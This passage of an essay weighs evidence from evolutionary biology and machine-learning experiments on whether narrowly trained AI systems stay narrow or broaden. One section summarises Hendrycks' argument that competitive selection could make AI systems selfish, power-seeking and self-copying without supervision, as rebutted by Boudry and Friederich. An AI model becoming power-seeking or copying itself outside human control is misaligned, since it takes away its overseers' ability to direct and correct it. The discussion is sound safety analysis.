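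Fasanello and colleagues' experiment with yeast grown in salt or copper gives an idea of how often breadth comes without a loss of performance. In the varied treatments, the dose alternated every day, or about every ten generations. The researchers plotted each lineage's gain in fitness without added stress against its gain under heavy stress, then drew a straight line from the average specialist in one condition to the average specialist in the other. Lineages below this line had given up some performance for their breadth. Under salt, 55 per cent of 105 lineages fell clearly below the line, 29 per cent were close to it and 16 per cent were clearly above. Under copper, the figures for 88 lineages were 52, 39 and 9 per cent.

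The copper result needs explaining because yeast that specialized in copper had shown little sign of a trade-off. If adapting to copper does no harm elsewhere, generalists should have been able to match the specialists in both conditions. Fasanello and colleagues suspect that most generalists were adapting toward the same fitness, but more slowly.

### Why generalists adapt more slowly

The biologists Michael Whitlock and Tadeusz Kawecki explained in the 1990s why this might happen even without any trade-off. Their argument starts from the fact that most useful mutations disappear. A new mutation exists in a single individual, which may die or leave no offspring through bad luck. Suppose that the average individual leaves one offspring and a carrier of the mutation leaves 1 + s. Let p be the chance that the carrier's descendants never die out. They die out only if the line of every one of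 its offspring does, and if family sizes vary at random (following a Poisson distribution), this gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s is small, p is close to 2s. A mutation with a 10 per cent advantage therefore has only about a 20 per cent chance of spreading through the population, an example that Discover's *Out of the boundary* also gives.

A mutation might raise fitness by 2 per cent in one environment and have no effect in another. In a specialist that always lives in the first environment, s is 0.02 and the mutation's chance of spreading is about 0.04. In a generalist that spends half its time in each environment, the average advantage is 0.01 and the chance is about 0.02. The mutation would have to arise about 25 times in the specialist, or about 50 times in the generalist, before one copy could be expected to spread.

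A generalist can use more resources, so it may have a larger population. Visher and Boots point out that this can cancel the disadvantage, since a population twice as large produces twice as many new mutations. But each successful mutation still spreads more slowly. In a population of a million, a mutation with an advantage of 0.02 takes roughly 1,400 generations to go from one copy to nearly everyone, and one with an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly 2,800. During that time, other useful mutations can arise in rival lineages, and the environment can change.

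Selection against harmful mutations weakens in the same way. Kawecki, Barton and Fry (1997), in *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats*, modelled a population that gets few of its offspring from one of its habitats. If that habitat supplies 5 per cent of them, a mutation that lowers fitness there by 2 per cent reduces the population's overall fitness by only 0.1 per cent. Such mutations can build up until the population can hardly live in the minor habitat. It then becomes a specialist, even though no mutation helped it in its main habitat. This is the same process as the mutation accumulation in the *E. coli* experiment, except that here the organism still uses the ability occasionally.

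Slower adaptation hurts a generalist more when useful mutations tend to help in only one environment. A mutation that helps in both environments spreads as quickly in a generalist as in a specialist, and the surveys of single mutations in *E. coli* found many that affected growth on several foods. The disadvantage also depends on whether the environment keeps changing. A generalist can eventually catch up if the environment becomes stable, but a parasite with several hosts may always be behind if a host keeps evolving new defences.

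Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, argue that this lag explains why generalists haven't displaced specialists, though they note that nobody has tested this directly. They also describe an experiment in which breadth seemed to restrict later broadening. Specialist viruses gained the ability to infect a new host through at least nine different mutations in several genes, while viruses that had already broadened their range did so through only one or two, all in the same gene. A narrow organism can therefore have more ways to broaden than a broad one, which is a reason not to assume that an organism that is narrow now lacks the capacity to broaden. In the mite experiment, by contrast, the broader populations did better on unfamiliar plants, but that experiment measured how well the mites did on arrival, whereas the virus experiment counted the mutations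 through which the viruses could adapt.

### Crowding on a preferred resource

Competition can push a population towards new resources even if its environment never changes. Suppose a patch of good food provides 100 units a day, shared equally among the animals that feed there, while an animal that moves to a patch of poor food can collect 20. If four animals share the good patch, each gets 25 units and has no reason to leave. If ten share it, each gets 10, and the first to move doubles its intake. Companies in a crowded market may have a similar reason to look for new uses for their products.

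In a study published in 2001, Daniel Bolnick tested this idea on fruit flies. He gave caged flies both normal food and food containing cadmium, a toxic metal, and put less food in some cages to increase competition. According to UC Davis' *Competing Fruit Flies Show Evolution in Action*, none of the flies would eat the cadmium food at first. In the crowded cages some began to eat it, and their offspring inherited the habit. In as few as four generations, groups of flies were living on food with different amounts of cadmium, and this happened fastest where competition was strongest.

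Bono, Gensel and colleagues (2012), in *Competition and the origins of novelty*, ran a comparable test with a virus that infects bacteria. Half the bacteria in each culture were the virus's usual host, and half were a new host that it could infect only after a mutation. The researchers created strong competition by starting with one virus particle for every ten bacteria, and weak competition by starting with one for every thousand. After every six hours of growth, they moved some of the viruses to fresh bacteria, 20 times in all. Generalist viruses, which could infect both hosts, arose earlier and more often under strong competition. Under weak competition, they appeared on only one of the three new hosts tested, the one on which such mutants grew best. Starting each round with 100,000 viruses or with 10 million made no detectable difference, so the supply of mutations probably did not limit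 how often generalists arose.

In most populations, the generalists were on course to replace the specialists completely, although theory had suggested that the ability to infect a new host would come with a disadvantage and that the two types would coexist. Only 6 of 27 generalist lineages grew much worse on the usual host. Most of the generalists also attached to the new host slowly, so they seldom infected it while the usual host was plentiful and turned to it mainly after the usual host had run out. They were bad at using the new host, but no competitor was using it at all, and the ability had almost no drawback.

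Competition had the opposite effect in flour beetles, narrowing their niche. In *Intraspecific competition reduces niche width in experimental populations*, Parent, Agashe and Bolnick (2014) introduced corn flour to beetles whose ancestors had eaten wheat flour for more than 250 generations. They first mixed the two flours so that the beetles could not choose between them, and counted how many eggs females laid on each mixture. The best diet was 41 per cent corn for a beetle living alone and 59 per cent for beetles living 200 to a container, so crowding should have pushed the beetles towards corn.

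When the researchers let the beetles choose between flours placed side by side, corn made up about 20 per cent of the diet at low density and less as density rose. The chemical make-up of the beetles' bodies showed what they had eaten. Females also laid a smaller share of their eggs in corn when crowded. Parent and colleagues tested several explanations, including cannibalism of eggs and a greater dislike of corn that other beetles had fouled, and found support for none of them. They suggest, without evidence, that stress or hunger makes beetles worse at comparing foods.

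The beetle study doesn't contradict the virus result, because it measured choices within a lifetime and in the next generation of larvae, not genetic change over many generations. Beetles that ate more corn would have left more offspring, so selection might eventually have produced a population that ate more of it. The experiment does show that a benefit from broadening is not enough to cause it. Some process also has to find the new resource and keep using it, and behaviour under pressure can revert to what is familiar.

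### A broad population or broad individuals

The fruit flies and the viruses broadened in different ways. The flies appear to have divided into groups that used different foods, while single virus particles gained the ability to infect two hosts. Ecologists separate these with a sum. If breadth is the variance in the size of prey that a population eats, then

population breadth = average breadth within individuals + variation between individuals

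Suppose half the fish in a lake eat prey averaging 2 millimetres and half eat prey averaging 6, and the variance within each fish's diet is 1. The two averages are each 2 millimetres from the overall mean of 4, so the variance between fish is 4 and the population's total breadth is 5. A second lake where every fish eats prey averaging 4 millimetres, with a variance of 5, has the same breadth. A biologist who recorded only the total could not tell which lake held the specialists.

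The two parts can change independently. Bolnick, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Ecological release from interspecific competition…*, put 40 sticklebacks, a small fish, into each of 20 enclosures in a Canadian lake. They added young trout, sculpin (another small fish), both or neither, and examined the sticklebacks' stomachs after 15 days. Without trout, the stickleback population's diet was about 10 per cent broader because individuals differed more from one another. Without sculpin, each stickleback's own diet was about 20 per cent broader, but individuals also became more alike, so the population's diet was no broader. Competition from another species had narrowed individual diets, whereas crowding within a species often broadens them.

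The mosquito parasites that evolved on a mixture of hosts might also have been a mixture of specialists. Legros and Koella think this unlikely. Switching hosts every generation should remove specialists, yet parasites that did so gave nearly the same result. A mixture of specialists should also have infected each mosquito line about as well as the best specialist for that line, since the researchers used a high dose of spores.

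Pressure to cover more tasks could likewise either add new specialists to Drexler's collection of AI services or broaden the existing services. Only broadening would violate the limits Drexler sets on each service.

### What varied goals require of an agent

Training one network on many tasks mostly rules out the fruit flies' solution, because the same network has to serve every task. The network could still stay narrow by learning a separate response for each task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this stops being possible once the goals are varied enough and require enough steps. An agent that reliably achieves such goals must have learned to predict its environment.

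The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. In each state s the agent chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with some fixed probability P. A goal can be a single outcome or a chain of up to n outcomes, and it can offer alternatives, such as "do this and then that, or else do something different". The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who can watch how the agent responds to these goals can then work out an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

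√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event's true probability is 0.5 and the agent has no avoidable failures, the error is at most 0.07 when n is 101 and at most 0.022 when n is 1,001.

The proof uses bets. Suppose a certain action opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals over 100 attempts, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If k is 20, a good agent bets on more than 20 openings, and if k is 90, it bets on at most 90. Its choice switches when k is close to 70, which reveals the probability. To choose correctly for every k, the agent must in some way contain this number.

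An agent that cares only about the next outcome reveals much less. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same action whether the chances of success were 90 and 80 per cent or 60 and 10 per cent. Its choices therefore give no useful estimate of either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such one-step goals without having learned the probabilities.

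The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. It also requires the agent to do well on every goal up to the given length, including odd ones such as the bet about the door. That last requirement may be stricter than necessary, because in simulations of small environments Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate predictions even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Their result also doesn't show how a network stores its predictions, or whether anybody could find them by looking at its weights.

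A strong chess engine does not meet the conditions, because it pursues one goal. An agent that could reach any chess position on request would need a thorough model of chess but no model of people. The theorem therefore does not imply that competence in one domain spreads to others. It does imply that training an agent for many long goals within a domain gives it knowledge it can also use for untrained goals in the same environment. If people are part of that environment, as they are for an assistant that must order supplies and negotiate delivery dates, the agent needs to predict how people respond. This is a problem for designs such as STEM AI that rely on the AI's ignorance of people, and it gets worse as the goals get longer.

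### How many tasks a network must see

The theorem doesn't specify how much variety a network needs in practice to learn something general. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured this on a simple problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each output was a weighted sum of the input's parts, with the hidden numbers as weights, plus noise. The network received up to 16 inputs with their outputs, then had to predict the output for another input without changing its own weights.

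A network can do this well in two ways. It can memorize the hidden lists from its training tasks and work out from the examples which one applies, which is the best possible strategy on those tasks but fails on new ones. Or it can estimate the hidden numbers from the examples alone using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works equally well on any task. Networks trained on few tasks memorized the lists. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, on the order of 10,000 in the main set-up, networks did something close to ridge regression and could solve tasks they had never seen. This general method was slightly worse than memorizing on the training tasks, so the training objective alone does not explain why the networks learned it.

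Results from video games are similar. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 16 games with program-generated levels, using between 100 and 100,000 levels of each. With few levels, the agents learned those levels and did much worse on new ones. In some games the gap closed only after about 10,000 levels. In many of the games, training on more levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels, so a developer who cared only about those levels would still have had reason to add variety.

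In both experiments, the networks became general only within the family of tasks they had trained on. The regression networks could do only regression, and each agent played one game. Variety within a specialty can therefore make a narrow system more reliable without making it broad, which supports the safety proposals. But it is hard to decide where a specialty ends, since variety within driving, for example, includes police officers' gestures and handwritten signs.

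Further training can also undo a general method. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed networks through training on the same regression problem. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, then specialized in those tasks. They attribute this to a tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. The networks learn the general method first because it is simpler, but if training lasts long enough they memorize the training tasks, which gives a lower error on them. Such a network would therefore appear broader if tested midway through training than at the end.

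## How far findings about evolution apply to trained networks

Regression networks that first find a general method and then memorize their training tasks closely resemble yeast whose early gains in other environments turn into losses. The resemblance could be superficial, because natural selection filters random mutations over many generations, while gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. A biological finding is evidence about networks only if its cause in organisms also operates in training.

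### Whether evolution is evidence at all

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, applies much the same test to another analogy. Human abilities grew slowly for a very long time and then very fast, and some people expect AI to make a similar leap. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most animals, all of that learning is lost at death, and natural selection makes only one small change to the species' genes per generation. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

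AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then throw away the result, so they have no comparable gain to make by starting to keep it. Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, we shouldn't use evolution even as an illustration.

This is a good objection to any argument that AI will become general because life did. Pope also expects AI systems to have difficulty extending their competence to a new domain without data from it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants narrow systems to stay narrow. But the objection has to be made separately for each finding, because some findings depend on how organisms inherit traits and others hardly do. Levins' frontier hardly does, because it describes which combinations of skills are attainable. If no network of a given size can be excellent at two tasks, neither gradient descent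 nor natural selection will find one that is. The frontier's shape still has to be measured in networks, because measurements in yeast only establish its shape for yeast.

### Why an unused skill does not decay by itself

Mutation accumulation, to which Leiby and Marx attributed most of the narrowing in *E. coli*, has no close counterpart in training. Mutations occur in DNA whether or not the organism currently needs it, but gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the training examples, because otherwise its gradient is zero. Developers usually estimate gradients from small random batches of examples, which makes the updates noisy, but this noise doesn't change weights that affect none of the examples. Weights also stop changing once training ends.

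The nearest thing to decay is a technique called weight decay, in which developers shrink every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ sets the strength, then after t steps an unused weight has shrunk to

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of its original size. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, it keeps about 90 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps and 37 per cent after 100,000. A long run could therefore erode an unused skill that a short one would barely touch. Unlike mutation, though, weight decay has a rate that the developer chooses, and the developer can set it to zero.

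Few skills are likely to depend only on weights that the trained task never uses. Most share weights with it, and this gives pleiotropy a real counterpart. The side effect of one training step on another task, about −η(g₁ · g₂), can be a gain or a loss. But if earlier training brought the second task's loss to a minimum, its slope g₂ is zero and this term vanishes. The remaining effect is about

½ΔᵀHΔ

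where Δ is the total change in the weights and H measures how sharply the second task's loss curves around its minimum. At a minimum this quantity can't be negative, so new training either harms the old skill or leaves it alone, and moving the weights twice as far in the same direction does four times the harm. For a skill that the network never mastered, g₂ isn't zero and the side effects can go either way. So harm should fall mainly on skills a network has already mastered, and benefits on skills with room to improve. The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights.

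### What an unused skill costs

Organisms also lose skills because keeping them takes energy. A cave fish with eyes spends energy on them even though it can't use them. An ordinary neural network does the same arithmetic with all its weights for every input, so forgetting how to write recipes wouldn't make it run faster. Disuse alone therefore shouldn't cause training to remove a skill. A skill is at risk only when the task being trained needs the weights that skill uses, and a large network with spare capacity could keep many unused skills.

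The cost of keeping idle skills matters again when developers choose between versions of a model. A company that pays for every calculation may replace a large model with a smaller one, which may not have room for those skills. This part of Drexler's argument about cost still applies, but it depends on a developer deciding to shrink the model. Mixture-of-experts networks weaken even that incentive, because idle experts add little computation.

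### Programs that mutate and compete

In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) studied a case between biology and machine learning using Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program can gain extra processing time, which works like food, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever they match. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, and building EQU from it takes at least 19 instructions.

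Ostrowski began with ten generalist ancestors, each able to perform EQU and five to eight of the other functions. Each ancestor founded ten populations of 3,600 programs, which evolved for thousands of generations in an environment that rewarded only EQU, with about one new mutation per ten offspring. The software recorded the whole line of descent from each ancestor to the most common program at the end, so Ostrowski could find every mutation that had removed a function and measure whether it had helped the program carrying it.

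All 100 populations became fitter, and 95 came to perform EQU more often, many of them tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. Only seven lost every other function.

Of the 470 mutations that permanently removed a function, 167 (36 per cent) were beneficial, compared with 24 per cent of mutations that removed nothing. Selection for EQU therefore caused more losses than chance would explain, but most losses came from neutral or harmful mutations. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes harmful pleiotropy as the primary cause of narrowing in Avida, which is a stronger claim than these counts support. When Ostrowski varied the mutation rate thirtyfold and adjusted the length of the runs to compensate, the share of losses caused by beneficial mutations changed only modestly, from 41 per cent at the lowest rate to 30 per cent at the highest.

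Nearly two thirds of the losses therefore happened in a way that gradient descent doesn't reproduce. Some of the remaining losses have no direct counterpart in training either. A beneficial mutation could remove a function because the function interfered with EQU or because performing it wasted processing time. Only interference has a direct counterpart in training, but Ostrowski counted the two together.

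The functions that survived are more informative about networks. Ostrowski disabled each ancestor's instructions one at a time to find out which functions needed them. Functions that relied only on instructions EQU also needed were the most likely to survive. For instance, all ten populations from one ancestor kept the function OR, though it was not rewarded. To check that the programs had enough time to lose such functions, Ostrowski ran ten more populations from the ancestor whose descendants had kept the most, this time with no rewards at all, and these populations lost every function.

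Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, went on to test how firmly the surviving functions were attached. They ran 100 populations under each set of rewards, using two of the original ancestors:

| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Other function | Populations that lost the other function when it had no effect on rewards | Populations that lost it when it carried a penalty |
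|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| A | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| B | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| B | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

The pattern is lopsided because the simple functions are parts of the complex one. Selection for EQU also preserves OR, but selection for OR does not preserve the extra instructions that EQU needs.

AND was the hardest to remove, apparently because most mutations that would have disabled it also damaged EQU. Of 46 populations that lost it, 27 did so through two or more mutations at once, about 12 times as often as expected by chance. Populations that had evolved under the penalty for AND also performed EQU more often, an average of 343 times per life cycle compared with 261 for the others, and they were fitter even in an environment with no penalty. Some populations had evidently kept AND because they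 couldn't reach a better version of EQU by small steps, not because the best version required it.

The argument about shared parts applies whether changes come from mutation or from training. If a medical model needs to read to answer medical questions, further medical training will tend to preserve its ability to read, and perhaps whatever else reading makes possible. But an instruction in Avida either works or doesn't, whereas a network's weights change by degrees, and training can alter a shared part in ways that suit one skill better than another. The Avida results are therefore a reason to look for overlap between skills in networks, but locating that overlap requires experiments on networks themselves.

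### Learning theory applied to evolution

Some biologists and computer scientists have taken ideas in the other direction. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, used machine learning to predict when evolution prepares organisms for environments they have never met. They simulated a network of genes that switch one another on and off and so turn an initial pattern of gene activity into an adult body. Its fitness was

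f = ½(1 + P · S/N) − λc

where P is the adult's list of N traits, S is the list that the current environment favours, c is the cost of the connections between genes and λ sets how much that cost matters.

The researchers drew eight insect-like target bodies that combined the same few parts in different ways, for example with or without front wings. They evolved the gene network using only three of these targets, then gave it random starting patterns and recorded which bodies it produced.

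With no penalty on connections, the result depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and three of the bodies that had never been targets, though it still produced the targets more often.

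Adding random noise to the targets improved on this somewhat, as did a penalty on strong connections. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best, and the network then produced all eight bodies. If the penalty was too large, the network learned nothing useful. Machine-learning researchers use the same measures to reduce over-fitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Over-fitting also occurred here. Without noise or penalties, the match to the three practised targets kept improving, while the match to the full set of eight improved at first and then got worse.

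Parter, Kashtan and Alon found something similar in an earlier simulation of logic circuits and RNA molecules (*Facilitated Variation*, 2008). They varied the goals by recombining the same subgoals, and the evolved systems then adapted quickly to new combinations.

Kouvaris and colleagues regard evolution and learning as two instances of the same principles. Their results support this view within their model, but the model omits much of what distinguishes evolution from learning. It represents a whole population by one genotype and keeps a mutation only if it raises fitness, so neutral mutations never accumulate. Sparse connections also suited targets made of independent parts, and might not suit others. Because the predictions came from machine learning, citing their success as new evidence about neural networks would be circular.

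The finding that rapid switching between environments forces a compromise clearly shouldn't carry over to language models. The gene network had to compromise because it could not detect which environment it was in. A language model's input indicates whether the task is translation or coding, so the model can respond differently to each. Mixing many tasks in one training run therefore does not favor an average of them.

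The study is still useful for thinking about latent breadth. When the researchers froze the connections and let only the starting pattern evolve, the networks that generalized best also reached unfamiliar targets soonest. Pressure toward simplicity had made them quick to adapt as well as broad. A penalty on strong connections works much like weight decay, so weight decay may both erode unused skills and favour solutions that extend to related tasks. We can't determine from biology which effect is larger in a real network.

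### Breeders in place of nature

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to a different use of evolution. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish and power-seeking. His argument rests on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some kinds leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many docile dogs.

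Boudry and Friederich focus on who controls reproduction, and consider AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Engineers also make changes deliberately, sometimes redesign a system from scratch and borrow freely from competitors, which takes AI further from the standard case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems able to copy themselves without supervision could come under natural selection and become dangerous. They also stress that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight.

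Boudry and Friederich's argument concerns selfishness, but it applies at least as well to breadth. If developers choose the environment, whether a system broadens or stays narrow depends on what they and their customers want, and evolution doesn't imply either outcome. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition because customers or regulators insisted on safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. Customers also demand narrowness less than they demand safe aircraft, and may see extra abilities as a bonus.

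Crowding pushed viruses and fruit flies towards new resources. For AI systems, it operates only in this market, because a model's training loss on an example doesn't depend on how many other models have learned it.

Breeders also can't select for traits they don't observe. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A developer who tests a system only on its specialty could likewise pick, without knowing it, a version with much more latent ability outside that specialty than the other versions have. Choosing the training data gives the developer only partial control, because nobody reads all of it. Lenski chose what went into his flasks of bacteria, and one population still evolved to eat an ingredient he hadn't intended as food.

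### Copying skills between models

Organisms that lose an ability usually have to evolve it again, but a developer can restore a model's lost skill by copying it from another model. This can be done through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, or merging, which combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, but they have no archive of every ancestor to draw on. Loss is therefore a much weaker barrier in AI, because even if a specialist has lost a skill completely, its owner may have an older version that still has it. Copying can also help keep systems narrow, since a developer can distil one skill from a general model into a small model and leave out the rest.

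The closest biological process to merging is recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents. In the simulations in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, populations adapting to a common environment adapted poorly to a rarer, equally good one, even though there was no trade-off between the two. This interference was much worse when recombination was rare.

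Training has a similar imbalance. If a task makes up 5 per cent of the examples, it gets only 5 per cent of the weight in the average loss, so the other tasks largely determine each update. Training the minor skill in a separate copy of the network and merging it back might avoid this, much as recombination does. But averaging two sets of weights is cruder than exchanging intact genes and can damage both skills.

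### Which findings to keep

| Finding in organisms | What corresponds to it in training | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection on one task can leave many other abilities intact | The loss ignores other abilities and has no reason to remove them | Evidence |
| Performance varies more on unselected tasks than on the selected one | Nothing in the loss holds untrained abilities in place | Evidence |
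| Abilities that share parts with the specialty tend to survive | Skills share weights | Evidence |
| Trade-offs often appear late | A network may run out of spare capacity | Hypothesis |
| Early improvements are broad and later ones more specific | Unknown | Hypothesis |
| Rarely used abilities improve slowly | Rare tasks have little influence on each update | Hypothesis |
| Crowding favours new resources | Companies look for less crowded markets | Hypothesis about products, not networks |
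| Unused abilities decay at a rate set by mutation | None, apart from weight decay | Drop |
| Losing an idle ability saves energy | None, unless a developer shrinks the model | Drop |
| Most useful mutations disappear by chance | None, because training calculates its updates | Drop |

The three findings marked as evidence pass Pope's test because they follow from keeping whatever scores better, not from how organisms inherit traits. They show what can happen to a specialist under further optimization, but not how often it happens in networks. Figures given in generations don't apply to networks either, since a generation of bacteria doesn't correspond to any number of training steps.

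The most important difference is that trained networks don't lose unused abilities through random mutation, as organisms do. They lose abilities mainly when new training interferes with them or when somebody deliberately removes them. A narrow network is therefore less likely than a bacterium to become narrower over time, and a broad network that a company uses for a single job could remain broad indefinitely.

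## What training on one domain does to ability in others

A general model can do one narrow job and remain general. Narrow training can also improve abilities it didn't target, which is a bigger problem for confining a system to one domain. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from language models.

### Measuring transfer

Researchers measure transfer by testing a model on many tasks, training it further on one domain, and then repeating the tests. Both versions of the model have the same size, design and earlier training, so these can't cause a difference in scores, as they could in a comparison between two products.

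Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, summarize such comparisons in an index. They divide the gain on each test by the original score, average these relative gains within each group of tests, and calculate

index = 100 × (average gain outside mathematics) / (average gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that other abilities improved along with mathematics, but the ratio can mislead, so raw scores are safer to rely on. One model improved only slightly at mathematics and got worse on two of four other reasoning tests, yet its index was 741.5. The index was so high because the model had improved enormously on a planning test where it started very low, and the formula divided this gain by the small one in mathematics.

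Raw scores can understate a model's ability, because the marking program may reject a correct answer that isn't in the form it requires. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It scored 9.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on questions with ten options, and 45.7 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It can hardly have learned that much law and history from mathematics, so the training probably taught it to finish with an answer the marking program could read.

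Fine-tuning can make a model appear to lose an ability it still has. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, traces a fall in scores on a commonsense test to the answer format and concludes that almost none of the apparent forgetting was real.

The starting model also affects what a result means. Qwen and similar models have already learned from a very wide range of text, including a great deal of code and science, so one that programs better after mathematical training could already program beforehand. Such a result is evidence about general models adapted to one job, but it doesn't show that a network trained only on mathematics would learn to program.

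### Mathematics taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics questions. One copy was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions that had reached the right final answer. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and a program rewarded the correct ones. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

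| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The planning test again accounts for much of the difference between the averages in the middle row. Without it, they are 36.6 before training, 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. The supervised model therefore gained almost nothing on average across the other three tests, and its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The reinforcement learning model improved at programming, to 40.6, and followed instructions as well as before.

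Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found the same difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, although those models differ in many other ways. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports smaller gains. After training on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but it added little outside mathematics.

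### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Two models can become equally good at a new task but forget very different amounts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. At any given level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on unrelated tests.

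Their explanation concerns how far training moves a model's answers from the ones it used to give. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the trained model's probability, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and a wrong answer 20 per cent. A model that gives A 74 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent is 99 per cent accurate, with a divergence of about 0.43. A model that gives A 1 per cent of the time and B 98 per cent is equally accurate, but its divergence is about 2.74.

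Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains on answers the model itself produces. It makes the correct ones more common without pushing the model to replace one kind of correct answer with another. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain, so if the person who wrote them preferred a kind of answer the model rarely gives, the model has to change a lot.

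To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct response to a picture of a 4, so the network could be right in many ways. They then measured how much of its ability to recognize clothes it lost. Divergence on the digit task predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the same curve fitted both training methods. In language models the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

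They then worked out which set of correct labels would require the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it shows that forgetting depends on how different the new answers are from the old ones, and that reinforcement learning offers no special protection. A version of reinforcement learning that used only successful attempts also preserved earlier abilities, so learning from mistakes does not explain the reduced forgetting.

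Later work also finds a difference between the methods but complicates the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning leaves more of a model's internal circuits intact, though the model learns the new task more slowly. It also finds that divergence does not fully predict forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to training tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, and reports much less forgetting when training takes the model's confidence into account. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large pretrained robot models forgot little when trained on one task after another with reinforcement learning, but forgot heavily with supervised fine-tuning.

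Reinforcement learning on a specialty is a poor way to make a general model narrow, because the model can become an excellent specialist and still keep most of its other skills.

### Longer and larger supervised training

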